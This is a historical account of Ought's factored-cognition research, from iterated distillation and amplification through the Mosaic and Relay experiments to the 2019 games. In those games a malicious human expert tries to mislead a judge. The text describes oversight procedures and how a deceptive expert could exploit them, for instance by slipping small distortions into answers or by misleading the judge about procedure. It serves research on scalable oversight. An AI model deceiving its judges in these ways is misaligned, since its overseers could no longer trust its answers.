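# From Ought's factored-cognition experiments to the Elicit research assistant

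## What Ought set out to test

Ought was an American non-profit that worked on using machine learning (software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) to help people think through hard questions. Andreas Stuhlmüller founded it after a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT and a postdoc at Stanford. In May 2018, when Ought was still new, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy recommended $525,000 for it. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists Ought as a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity. Jungwon Byun, formerly head of growth at the lending company Upstart, later became chief operating officer, and Ought came to list her as a cofounder. Ought's website described the organisation as "somewhere between a research lab and a startup".

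Ought cared about questions whose answers nobody can easily check. A program that plays Go wins or loses, so its makers can train it on the result. In a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller contrasted this with the question of whether someone who wears glasses should have laser eye surgery. One adviser says no, because the risks outweigh the benefits. Another says yes, because the operation pays for itself over ten years. Both answers sound plausible, and the person asking cannot tell which is better. Waiting for the outcome helps little, since it may be years away and need interpreting. Checking the advisers' reasoning is also hard, because they know more than the person asking. Stuhlmüller also assumed that the advisers care only about how their answers are scored, which is roughly the position of a machine-learning system in training.

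Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* explains why the obvious ways of training a machine on such questions have limits. If developers train it on tasks paired with human solutions, it gets no better than the solutions people can write. If they reward it for answers that seem good, it learns to produce answers that seem good, whether or not they are. Ought conceded that these were straw men, since nobody would apply a sophisticated algorithm so crudely, but it thought even much better algorithms would have the same limits.

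### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

Ought's alternative started from a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition* about which questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. The person could easily look up a fact, but not explain a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry if they had never heard of it. In the thought experiment, the person then gets up to 100 assistants, each a copy of the person with the same ability and motivation. Each assistant has 15 minutes of its own time but works so fast that its answer comes back at once. Every assistant also gets 100 assistants, and so on.

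Each added level of assistants multiplies the work by about 100, while the person at the top still waits only 15 minutes. With one level, 100 assistants working 15 minutes each do 25 hours of work. With two levels, 100 × 100 × 15 minutes makes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. A third level would bring 250,000 hours. These figures count only the lowest level. With two levels, the people above it add another 25 hours and 15 minutes.

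Someone who spends 2,500 hours on supersymmetry learns physics along the way, but nobody in the tree of assistants works for longer than 15 minutes or keeps anything except what other people write down for them. Ought calls this factored cognition, meaning thinking that is divided into many small, mostly independent tasks, whose workers need not know the whole problem.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the mechanics with a multiplication. A worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and asks two subquestions. One copy of the worker returns 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700. Another, which doesn't need to know about 351, returns 50 × 5019 = 250,950. The original worker then asks for the sum of those two numbers and 5,019, gets 1,761,669, and replies with it.

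Ought turned this into a question about algorithms. The worker, H, is a helpful person with a computer science degree, no other special knowledge and 15 minutes to spare, who receives a piece of text and sends one back. Is there a procedure that takes a task, calls H up to *n* times with any amount of ordinary computation in between, and returns answers that keep improving as *n* grows? To simplify the question, Ought assumed that all workers try their best, leave for good after one short task, and have the same background knowledge.

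### One pass of iterated distillation and amplification

Hiring 10,000 people to answer one question is impractical. Ought's interest in the tree came from iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal for getting a machine to imitate the tree. Paul Christiano, a researcher then at OpenAI who also sat on Ought's board, made the proposal. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares IDA to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a slow search uses a neural network many times to find better moves than the network finds alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's choice directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved network.

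In IDA a person takes the place of the search. Suppose that a model A can already multiply by round numbers and add, but fails on 351 × 5019. One pass then goes like this:

1. H receives the question and sends A the subquestions above. H combines A's answers and replies 1,761,669. This is the amplification: H with several copies of A does better than A alone.
2. The system stores the question and the final reply, and does the same for a great many other questions.
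3. Training adjusts A until it gives such replies immediately, with no subquestions. This is the distillation.

On the next pass H can take on longer sums with a better assistant, because A now does in one step what used to take three calls. At the beginning A answers at random, so H ignores it and handles the easy questions alone, and A learns those first. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the person with assistants as only "modestly smarter" than the model at each point, with the model trained toward a target that changes as it improves. If all goes well, the final model approximates a team of people far too large to employ. Unlike in Go, there is no outside score for a good answer, so the only standard is how H splits questions and combines the answers.

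IDA needs thinking to be split into small tasks with little context because a model can imitate only what the record contains. After someone has worked on a question for a week, the reasons for their next step are mostly in their head. If they have seen only one screen, that screen and their response make a complete training example. Ought knew of no other concrete way to turn deliberation into data.

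Christiano and his coauthors tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting. They wrote that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", and Ought took up that question.

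### Capability and alignment

A system is aligned, in this field's usage, if it is trying to do what the people it works for want. Discussions of IDA often run this together with the question of how capable the system is. Cotra's summary keeps them apart by listing what has to hold:

- distillation must preserve alignment, so that the fast model does not pick up aims that its teacher lacked;
- amplification must preserve alignment, so that a group of aligned assistants does not go wrong as a group;
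- at least some people must be able to keep raising their ability, without limit, by delegating to assistants like themselves.

Ought's experiments addressed the last of these, the only one that concerns capability. If people who each see a fragment of a task cannot match one person who sees all of it, a system built on their work will lose out to systems built some other way, however well it behaves. Competitiveness is therefore necessary for the plan, but far from sufficient.

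Cotra also credited Ought with gathering evidence on how amplification affects alignment, which seems too generous. Ought started by assuming that all its workers were well motivated, which is much of what an alignment test would have to establish. It also had no trained system whose alignment anyone could examine; at the end of 2018, Ought (2018) reported that it was not actively working on machine-learning projects. The 2019 experiments came closer because they included an expert whose job was to mislead the judge, which tested whether a procedure for judging answers holds up against bad intentions. But that expert was a person following instructions, which tells us little about whether a model would acquire such intentions in training. Stuhlmüller, looking back on a talk he gave about the project in spring 2018, wrote that factored cognition was "not an approach to alignment on its own".

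### Christiano's case, and the doubt

In July 2019 Christiano publicly argued for supporting Ought, which was then spending around $1 million a year. He reasoned that training pushes a machine-learning system towards a measurable objective, so in the best case the system behaves like an expert whose pay depends on that objective. Somebody therefore has to design objectives that reward experts for revealing what they know, and human experts can stand in for the machines during that work. He wanted such experiments to be working well, at scale, before systems were powerful enough to take part in them. He also expected to learn enough to revise the scheme heavily or throw it out.

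Part of his case had nothing to do with alignment. He noted that it is easier to get someone to run a conference that earns high approval ratings than one that helps the participants work out how to get what they want. He thought better ways of delegating such open-ended work would be good for society, though finding them would not have been his highest priority without the link to AI.

Christiano thought Ought was probably the best place for an extra dollar of AI safety money. He disclosed that he was a donor and a board member. His endorsement and Open Philanthropy's are also less independent of each other than they look, because Open Philanthropy cited its trust in his judgement as one reason for its 2018 grant. Still, the argument about timing doesn't depend on factored cognition working. It requires only that finding out early whether it works costs little compared with finding out late,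 which was plausible at $1 million a year.

The main doubt is that some thinking may not divide into short pieces of work. Stuhlmüller had offered a hard case in 2018, a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has built up concepts and hunches from many easier problems, and these make this one solvable. A newcomer with 15 minutes has none of them, so other workers would have to spell them out in writing, and Stuhlmüller admitted that he did not quite know how. Ought granted that if short pieces of work were enough for every problem, no task would require years of learning, and it was "reasonable to expect that this isn't the case".

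In principle, a tree of workers can carry out any computation if the workers can ask subquestions and pass along references to data they have not opened. Each worker does a single step of a simple machine. It is still uncertain whether people who see only fragments can come up with the right program to run.

Ought had a partial reply. It did not mind if a tree took an enormous amount of work, because the trained model would replace the tree before anyone had to do that work. This addresses the worry of Christiano and colleagues that solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. It does not help the textbook reader, whose difficulty is not the amount of work. For that case, Ought said only that aiming for unlimited scaling might still produce systems that scale a long way before they stop.

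### Three commitments

Ought's early texts contain three commitments that its later product would test in practice.

The core of factored cognition is decomposition, which means splitting a question or task into smaller ones and combining their answers. According to the 2018 progress update, decomposition should produce pieces small enough that individuals "who don't know the big picture" can supervise them.

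Transparency of reasoning means that people can inspect the steps that led to an answer. In the taxonomy of amplification methods, it is a command that lets a worker retrieve the entire tree of questions and answers and ask questions about it, for instance whether any part of the computation searched through more than a million possibilities. Ought wanted this because the tree as a whole can go wrong even when each worker's step is sensible on its own.

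Process supervision means training or selecting a system by whether each step of its work is the right one, while outcome supervision judges the final results. Stuhlmüller called process supervision "internal supervision" in 2018, and later said he had mixed up several things under that name. He explained the idea more clearly in his 2019 talk, arguing that when outcomes are distant, one has to evaluate the process and the arguments behind a recommendation. By 2022 Ought was presenting Elicit, its research assistant, as a system based on supervising reasoning processes and, in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread, as "an implementation of factored cognition".

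Decomposition does not guarantee the other two, as IDA shows. People split the questions during training, but Christiano and colleagues say that the finished model discards the hierarchy and may solve the task in an entirely different way. Nobody can read its steps, and its training rewarded it for matching the hierarchy's final answers. This is why Stuhlmüller thought one might also need interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network.

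### From 2018 to 2023

In the autumn of 2018, volunteers used Ought's software to split reading and programming problems among themselves. In 2019 Ought turned to splitting up the task of judging answers, and in January 2020 it published a technical report on judging arguments one step at a time. LessWrong's *Ought*, the forum's index of posts on the organisation, dates Ought's turn to forecasting to November 2020, its call for testers of a research assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 to December 2020, and its essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" to April 2022. In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of Ought's staff moved there. Ought (2023) expected its operations to be minimal for the next few years and said it might resume work if Elicit returned a profit.

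## Experiments in splitting a task among people, 2018

By the summer of 2018, Ought had two pieces of software for splitting up questions but hardly any evidence about whether splitting them worked. In July it reported that it had run only informal tests, in which one person worked through a whole tree of questions alone. Someone who writes a subquestion and then answers it still remembers what it was for, so bad wording does no harm. Ought wanted to know how much harder the work becomes when each piece goes to someone who has seen none of the rest.

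During the rest of the year, Ought ran two kinds of experiment with volunteers. One used Mosaic, a web app in which participants had to work through a tree of questions and answers. In the other, Relay, participants each had ten minutes on a shared problem and could organise the work however they liked.

### How a question moved through Mosaic

Two contractors, Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, built the first version of Mosaic, and Zak Miller later overhauled it for use by groups. Participants do everything in workspaces, each of which is a single screen that one person sees. It has a question at the top, the subquestions people have asked about it so far, and room for a reply.

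In an invented example, the question is why a long passage mentions a beetle in its third paragraph. The first person to open the workspace sees the question and a link to the passage, and has 90 seconds. That isn't enough time to read the whole passage, so they ask "What is the main claim of paragraph three?" and attach the link. Mosaic creates a new workspace for the subquestion and shows it to someone else, who doesn't know about the original question. This person can open the paragraph and reply, or ask subquestions of their own. After they reply, the original workspace comes up again, possibly for a third person, who sees the question, the subquestion and its answer, and either replies or asks another subquestion.

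When a worker had to wait for the answer to a subquestion, Ought preferred to stop the clock and have a new worker continue afterwards, using only what the previous one had written down. Ought had considered the alternatives in its design notes. If the clock kept running during the wait, the whole tree would have only as much time as the person at the top, which would defeat the purpose. If the clock stopped and the same person carried on afterwards, they would have had extra time to think.

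Ought calls the link to the passage a pointer, a reference to text that stays hidden until someone opens it. A participant makes one by putting text in square brackets. If they ask "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next participant sees "What is #1 * #2?" and can open either number or pass it on unopened. A book becomes a chain of pointers, where opening #1 shows the first sentence and #2, opening #2 shows the next sentence and #3, and so on. Without pointers, participants could only ask about text short enough to fit in the question.

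Mosaic had two ways to keep the pieces small. A time budget for each workspace ran down while someone worked there, and that person could share it out among the subquestions they created. A bandwidth limit capped the number of characters that could enter or leave a workspace.

In July Ought still expected a human manager to hand out the tasks, but this proved harder than anticipated, and Miller wrote an automatic scheduler instead. The scheduler keeps two people from working on the same workspace at once, spreads the effort evenly over the top-level questions, and sends out subquestions before the questions that depend on them. Ought could run group sessions only once it had the scheduler. In the long run it wanted the question-answering system to make these decisions itself, by answering questions such as which workspace to show a given user next.

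In this design, if the person at the top of the tree splits the question badly, everyone below works on the wrong thing, and a wrong reply further down can spoil the final answer. *Networks of Workspaces*, Ought's sketch of the system it wanted to build, warned that recursive question-answering is hard in practice unless people can go back and improve a workspace after its reply has gone out. It proposed starting every workspace with a reply like "I don't know" and having a series of people each improve it a little. Whenever a reply changed, the system would mark the workspaces that relied on it as out of date and send them back for another look.

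### Reusing what people had already done

Mosaic ran entirely on human labour. Ought used *Patchwork*, a command-line program by Ben Weinstein-Raun, to explore how to reduce that labour. Patchwork shows the worker a question, a scratchpad for notes and the subquestions asked so far, with the answers hidden behind pointers. The worker has four commands: ask a subquestion, rewrite the scratchpad, unlock a pointer, or reply. Patchwork records each of these small steps along with exactly what was on the screen.

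Patchwork makes the strong assumption that a person who sees the same screen will always do the same thing. When a screen comes up again, Patchwork therefore takes the recorded action without showing the screen to anyone.

Reusing recordings would save little if every screen were different, but pointers make screens repeat. Suppose the question is "What is the length of list #1?" and the list is hidden. The worker asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, they reply 0. If not, they ask for the rest of the list, #2, then for the length of #2, and finally for one plus that length. These steps don't depend on what the list contains, so the same recording works for names or prices, and for three items or three thousand. Once the system also has recordings for the small subquestions, it can find the length of any list.

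Patchwork's documentation described several gaps. The program had no budgets, so it needed a special check to stop the automation from looping forever. Adding budgets would have made recorded work harder to reuse, because workers see the remaining budget, and a screen with 49 seconds left does not match a recording made with 50. Ought considered rounding budgets to the nearest power of ten or hiding them behind pointers. Failed subquestions were another problem. Workers could pass on an answer before it existed, and if the answer never came, someone could be asked "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

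Another gap made the reasoning less open to inspection than Ought wanted. A worker could look through the tree of earlier workspaces, but the tree did not show which pointers people had unlocked. An inspector could therefore see what a worker had asked and replied without knowing what the worker had read first.

Affable, Patchwork's successor, took the reuse further. Derek Elkins, whom Ought hired in November 2018, wrote it in Haskell, a programming language built around functions. Ought described Affable as an interpreter for a simple programming language whose code people supply bit by bit, as needed, by answering questions. Users can export the recorded actions as a fairly readable Haskell program and check it.

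Elkins tested how far this goes with the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function. The expression λx.x stands for the function that returns whatever it receives. He asked Affable what (λx.x)(λy.y) evaluates to. This applies the function to a copy of itself, so the answer is λy.y. He also asked about (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z). The function λx.λy.x takes two arguments and returns the first, so the answer is λw.w. He worked out both answers through questions and subquestions that followed the CEK machine, a standard procedure that tracks the current expression, the current values of the variables, and the work still to do.

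Those two examples were enough for Affable to evaluate every later expression without help, including exponentiation of numbers encoded as functions, and infinite loops. They were enough because each step depends only on whether the expression is a variable, a function definition, or one expression applied to another. The simpler example contains all three forms. The longer one adds a case where the machine must look past the most recent variable, y, to find x.

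Ought already knew that a tree of workers can in principle carry out any computation, and Elkins's test showed that a finite number of recorded actions is enough to automate it. But Elkins already knew the CEK machine and was writing down a program that other people had worked out, while the volunteers had to find a procedure for themselves. The volunteers also worked on questions in ordinary English. Two people rarely phrase a subquestion in the same words, so recorded actions that require an exact match could seldom be reused.

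### Seven evenings' worth of reading comprehension

Over about two months at the end of 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI) and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time spent discussing strategy and the software. In all but one session they answered questions about reading passages from the SAT, the American college admission test. In all but the last session they worked under time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

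Ought deliberately chose these atypical workers. Stuhlmüller explained that it is easy to do busywork that reveals nothing about the question of interest, so the early experiments were meant to get good feedback on the set-up, not to collect data about factored cognition. People who know the purpose of the research give better feedback, and they are close to the well-motivated worker that Ought's theory assumed.

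Ought at first asked users to hold back, for instance by not opening too many pointers, but in response to the feedback it soon let them do anything the software allowed. It also found that it needed mostly the same people each time, because they had to learn how to split questions. Participants also needed common rules, for example on whether to use all of a subquestion's time budget or hand back what they didn't need, since that choice affected everyone above them. They collected proposed rules in a shared document but were not yet following them consistently by the end of the year.

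The clearest result was that splitting a question among people made it much slower to answer. One that takes a single person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least 1 to 2 hours, or 6 to 24 times as long. If those hours are elapsed time, as the comparison with the one-hour sessions suggests, the total labour was greater still, because several people worked at once. Someone working alone reads the passage once and remembers it. In the tree, every participant has to work out what a subquestion means, find the relevant text, and write a reply that makes sense to someone who hasn't seen that text.

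As a result, the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Stuhlmüller felt confident that they could learn to answer such questions reliably with more total time and more practice. He may well have been right, but the hour-long sessions were too short to show it.

The time limit was part of the problem. Ninety seconds forced people to work in fragments, but it also made them frantic, so a group could fail because its members read or typed too slowly. Ought now leaned towards letting each workspace read and write at most about 400 characters, roughly a short paragraph. People could then think for as long as they liked but still couldn't take in the whole passage. If they failed, the likelier cause was that the question was hard to split, which was what Ought wanted to learn about. Short texts also repeat more often than long ones, which would help automation later.

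The change has a drawback that Ought did not discuss. Someone who spends half an hour thinking about 400 characters records very little of that thinking, so a model has less to learn from.

To deal with the lack of time, Ought added participants it called oracles, who had full background information and no limits. An oracle answered a subquestion directly, so nobody had to work out the tree beneath it. Ought wanted to use oracles where it was already clear that people could answer a subquestion by splitting it, and to save the other participants for the doubtful cases. In the beetle example, an oracle might say what the third paragraph claims, leaving the other participants to work out why the beetle is there.

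Oracles make a session take much less work, but each of their answers assumes that a group of limited workers would have reached the same one. Somebody has to judge which subquestions are safe to handle this way, and that judgement depends on an opinion about what people can split up, which is what the experiments are testing. An oracle also sees the whole problem, so its answers will seldom contain the kind of small error that accumulates in a real tree.

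### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

Mosaic was built on the assumption that a tree of questions is the right way to divide thinking. Relay, which Ben Goldhaber built and ran from September to November 2018, left out that structure to see what strategies people would invent. Players solved puzzles from Project Euler, a website that publishes mathematical problems to be solved by writing a program and checks the answers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over the document and the code, and the chain continued until somebody computed the right answer. Ought expected one of its players working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

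One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are more than 190 million, so listing them one by one is inefficient. A better program keeps a table of the number of ways to reach each total from 0 to 100. It starts with one way to reach 0. Then, for each number *k* from 1 to 99, it goes through the totals *n* in rising order and adds the entry for *n* − *k* to the entry for *n*. The final entry for 100 is the answer. Coming up with the table might take a player all of their ten minutes, but if they write the rule down this clearly, the next player can turn it into code without understanding why it works.

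By the end of 2018, Ought had counted 98 users, who had made 281 attempts over 47 hours and solved four problems. In the final count, 103 volunteer programmers had started 40 problems and spent 48 hours on them, with the same four solved. On "Prize Strings", three successive attempts built on each other and quickly reached the right answer. Thirteen attempts at "A Scoop of Blancmange" brought volunteers within 0.00000001 of the answer, but Project Euler doesn't accept an answer that is off by that much. Seven people made good progress on "Empty Chairs" without finishing.

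The longest chain had 41 players, who spent a total of almost seven hours on "Pandigital Step Numbers". In a step number, each digit differs from the next by exactly one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The puzzle asks how many numbers below 10⁴⁰ are both. A program can build such numbers digit by digit, using ten yes-or-no flags to record which digits it has used. The players' code did this, but one line set the flag for the number's first digit to "no" when it should have been "yes".

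The smallest pandigital step number is 9876543210, the only one with ten digits, because the rising sequence would start with a zero. The faulty program goes through all ten digits but never records the 9, so it rejects the number. It accepts a larger number only if the first digit appears again later. The total is therefore too low, and Project Euler reports only that the answer is wrong.

That line was still there when the code reached the last player. Ten minutes was too short for anyone to understand the puzzle, the method and the code well enough to notice that one of them did not fit. But a player could have caught the error in a minute by asking the program for the count below 10¹⁰. The right answer is 1, and a program whose only fault was that line would return 0. Tests of this kind were among the practices Ought found helpful.

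The other helpful practices also made things easier for the next player. Some players spent part of their turn restating the problem more simply and tidying the notes, which in some chains took an entire turn to read. Others kept a list of tasks and marked which were ready to start and which still needed to be made more concrete. Players also began to label their notes with square brackets and strike through dead ends, so a newcomer could see what to skip. One player recalled that the best turns had a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which they could do without understanding the full problem.

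These habits make Relay similar to Mosaic. Ought did not require players to split the problem into self-contained tasks, but the chains worked best when a player had done so for the next player. Debugging was the exception, since an error can lie in how two pieces fit together, and nobody who looks at only one piece will see it. Ought did not claim to have learned anything substantial about which strategies are best.

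### What small experiments could settle

Relay's result of four solved problems out of 40 doesn't show that factored cognition fails. Ought never ran a proper comparison with people who worked alone, so the 20 to 90 minutes given for one person is its own estimate. Skill at Project Euler puzzles varies widely, and some of the volunteers could not have solved these problems even with unlimited time. Most were strangers who played only a few rounds, and players usually needed several to learn that helping the next player matters more than making progress themselves. Ought moved to fixed teams to deal with this, and later dropped Relay.

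The volunteers also spent only 47 hours on 40 problems. That is about 70 minutes each, which is within the range one person would need without any handovers. Some problems got much less time, so many of the unsolved ones show only that people didn't work on them for long. The 41-player chain is better evidence because it got almost seven hours, several times what a solo player should need, and the additional players still did not get it past one wrong line.

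Stuhlmüller's reluctant verdict on the year was that factored cognition "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was judging the sessions against his own expectations, so someone who started out more sceptical could take them as bad news. He thought the experiments had probably not yet reached the hard core of the problem. Ought called all of them exploratory, meant to improve its methods and intuitions rather than provide much evidence either way, and expected this to continue for at least a few more months.

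The SAT questions show what he may have meant by the hard core. The participants divided the passage among themselves but relied on ordinary reading skill to understand each sentence. Stuhlmüller thought that people would in effect have to write down general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts for a system that is supposed to go far beyond the people who train it. He admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his 2018 talk, because its worked examples split up particular problems, which is easier.

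The whole design is also open to the objection that trees this small could neither confirm nor refute factored cognition. In Ought's thought experiment, two levels of assistants put 2,500 hours into a single question, while the seven Mosaic sessions put about 50 hours into all their questions together. Much of the labour in a full-sized tree would also come from automation, which neither Mosaic nor Relay had. If a group of ten fails at a hard problem, a defender of factored cognition can always reply that the tree was too small, and if it succeeds at an SAT question, a sceptic can reply that one person could have done it in ten minutes.

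I think the objection is mostly right about these experiments, but it need not apply to every small experiment. One could give the same question to groups with one, four and sixteen hours, and check whether more time still produces better answers. Ought could accept a method that took many hours, but not one whose answers stopped improving as hours were added. The Mosaic sessions ended after an hour, too soon to show whether that happens. The one Relay chain that ran long enough did stop improving, though a single bug may have been the cause.

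Ought concluded that it should keep changing the set-up before scaling up. Stuhlmüller later wrote that scaling up any earlier would have been a mistake, because the experiments had been changing so much from week to week. The largest change came in 2019, when Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and had them judge experts' answers instead.

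## Experiments in splitting the judging of answers, 2019

In March 2019, Ought moved from producing answers, which it called factored generation, to judging them, which it called factored evaluation. In factored generation, a participant might get the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and have to list them. In factored evaluation, the participant would instead decide whether "dog" or "cat" is a better answer. If the sentence is "The dog ran across the park", neither answer is complete, but the participant can quickly see that "dog" is better.

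### Why Ought changed the task

Ought turned to splitting the judging of answers partly because it had concluded, after a few experiments, that any interesting task needs an extremely large tree if people have to produce the answer piece by piece. Even with oracles, somebody had to choose which branches to work out. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary, who wins by finding a place where splitting the task fails and so looks for weak branches that an organiser hoping for good results might overlook. Ought noticed that this kind of experiment is already close to factored evaluation.

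Ought also thought that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, though solving it may take an hour. But a Sudoku is a favorable example, because it has rules that determine whether a solution is right, and the question about laser eye surgery has none.

Another reason came from machine learning. Factored generation gives a model examples to imitate, but when the model can't match them exactly, the examples don't show how bad its errors are. Suppose the example answer for the sentence above is "dog, park", and one model replies "dog" while another replies "dog, park, ran". The example doesn't show which wrong reply is worse. In factored evaluation, a judge compares the two replies, and the choice becomes the model's reward. Stuhlmüller described this in Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written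 version of his June 2019 talk, as effectively the same as amplification, except that the model learns from rewards in the distillation step.

The most consequential reason was that some experts can already give good answers, and Ought saw no point in rebuilding their abilities out of small pieces. In particular, it wanted to use machine-learning systems trained end to end, as long as people could evaluate their output. End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together to improve one overall measure, and usually nobody can say what each part of the resulting system does. Ought was now willing to let such a system work out an answer, provided that the judging was split into small steps.

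This made it easier to argue that the plan could be competitive. Factored evaluation can use the best available system and only has to judge its answers, whereas factored generation has to match that system. But the plan now depended far more on the judges. Nobody watched the expert work out an answer, so if the judges missed a flaw, nobody else was likely to catch it. Ought expected deployed systems to combine both approaches or use a different one with the advantages of each.

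### One game, step by step

Factored evaluation breaks a hard choice between answers into easier choices. Ought illustrated this with the eye surgery question. Someone who can't tell whether "yes" or "no" is the better advice can read ten Reddit posts and tell which of two lists matches the factors discussed in them. They can do the same with a recent clinical trial. With both lists, they can judge which of two experts has better described what matters in the decision. Once they also know how surgery and glasses compare on those factors, they can judge the advice itself.

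Ought's experiments used questions about short texts because hiding the text was a simple way to put the judge at a disadvantage. People played every role. Ought also ran small, separate projects with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

A typical question was what a reviewer for Pitchfork, an online music magazine, thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, about 110 words, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and each offered an answer. One expert was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge didn't know which was which and could ask up to six questions before choosing. The experts could mislead the judge in any way except by faking a quote's wording or its position in the text.

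In an invented game, the honest expert answers that the reviewer finds the album disappointing, and the malicious expert answers that the reviewer admires it. The game could go like this:

1. The judge asks which quote best shows the reviewer's overall opinion. The honest expert offers "a band running out of ideas", and the malicious expert offers "their boldest record yet". Both quotes are in the review.
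2. The judge's question starts a new game with a new judge, who has to choose between the two quotes. The new judge asks which words come just before "their boldest record yet".
3. That question goes to a third judge. The honest expert replies with the quote "The label calls it". The malicious expert can't invent other words, and a quote from elsewhere in the review would have the wrong position. The third judge picks the honest reply without asking anything.
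4. The second judge now knows that "their boldest record yet" is the record label's opinion, and picks the other quote.
5. The first judge receives "a band running out of ideas" as the answer to the question and decides that the reviewer was disappointed.

Every chain of questions has to end with a judge who can choose without asking anything. The chain in the invented game is short because the dispute comes down to the position of a few words. Ought's talk gave a harder example, Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The judge has to decide whether the plan could have worked, but cannot read the Wikipedia article about it. The judge asks for the best argument for one answer over the other, and then asks how strong that argument is. Looking up a quote does not settle the second question, so it may need a long chain of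 its own.

The game also differs from the training it was meant to prepare for. Ought imagined that the two answers would one day be samples from a language model, with the judge's choice as the reward. In the game, one answer was always honest, but a model could produce two wrong answers, and the judge could then at best reward the less wrong one.

### Trees that did not finish

A judge who uses all six questions starts six new games. If each of the six new judges also asks six questions, that adds 36, for 42 subquestions across two levels. A third level adds 216, for a total of 258. These are upper limits, since judges may ask fewer questions.

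Ought described an extreme case in which a tree ran for more than two months without anyone choosing an answer to the original question. The tree had 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. The number of subquestions isn't enough to determine how deep the tree was.

Scheduling probably added to the delay, along with size. There were 195 assignments in two months, or about three a day. By October more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on the experiments, three times the total for all seven Mosaic sessions of 2018. They took turns at whatever time suited them, so days could pass before the next person worked on a tree.

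An unfinished tree can't show whether a way of asking questions leads to the honest answer, so Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree, and on all other questions one expert yields to the other's answer. Only one question on each level leads to further questions, so three levels involve at most 18 questions instead of 258.

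The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of path. If the malicious expert slips small distortions into several answers, the honest expert can contest only one of them. That may be enough if exposing one distortion makes the judge distrust everything else from the same expert. If the judge treats it as one error among many good points, the other distortions still affect the judgment.

### What the players learned

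Skilled and well-trained participants still made mistakes, such as misreading a question or the text, and a single mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought's first idea for dealing with this was ensembling, or giving the same small task to several people and combining their answers, in this case by a vote.

The effect can be large. Suppose each judge chooses correctly 80% of the time, and a game depends on three judges in a row, as the invented one does. All three choose correctly in only 51% of games. If three people vote on each choice and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and all three majorities are right in 72% of games.

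Ensembling triples the work, and increases it much more if every voter asks their own subquestions, so it makes the trees larger while Ought was trying to shrink them. It also doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. In its next experiment, on movie reviews, Ought (2020) found that people rated the same step of an argument so differently that the results depended heavily on how it combined the ratings.

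Ought had also expected that players would discover good strategies for asking questions if it gave them rules and feedback. They came up with some interesting tactics, but many of these fitted only the rules of the game and Pitchfork reviews. Asking for the words before a quote, as in the invented game, is a tactic of this kind. It works because the rules guarantee that quotes are genuine, and someone asking about eye surgery has no such guarantee. Ought concluded that good strategies are hard to find, and that a few people with some background in probability and logic should work on them full-time. Ought listed four candidates:

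- Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, splits each expert's answer into separate claims. The experts provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better.
- In Malicious Credences, by Liam Donovan, the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it might mislead. The judge also asks for the evidence that would help most.
- "What procedure should I use?", by Christiano and William Saunders, always starts by asking the experts how the judge should decide between the answers. The judge then follows that procedure.
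- Factored Justification, by Saunders, and the similar Factored Explanation, by Mati Roy, require a complete argument for each answer at the start, laid out in a standard format. Judges then check the two arguments.

Two of these ask a malicious expert for probabilities or a procedure, and the expert will give misleading ones. The judge then needs another game to find out whose advice to follow. Requiring the whole argument at the start means judges no longer have to think of good questions, and the movie-review experiment took a similar approach. Ought thought that none of the four was sufficient on its own.

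By its own account, Ought had not shown by October 2019 that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. To meet its standard, the judge had to consistently select the honest answer, even against a malicious expert who was very strong or had many advantages. Ought now planned to have its own staff devise strategies that should carry over to other kinds of question, and to test them on single-level trees before adding more levels. It also recruited ten academics to review its experiments.

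### Weak judges since 2019

Language models can now play the experts and the judge. Most of the later research uses debate, a 2018 method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. A single judge normally reads the whole exchange, so these studies test whether a weak judge can choose well, but not whether many judges can divide the work.

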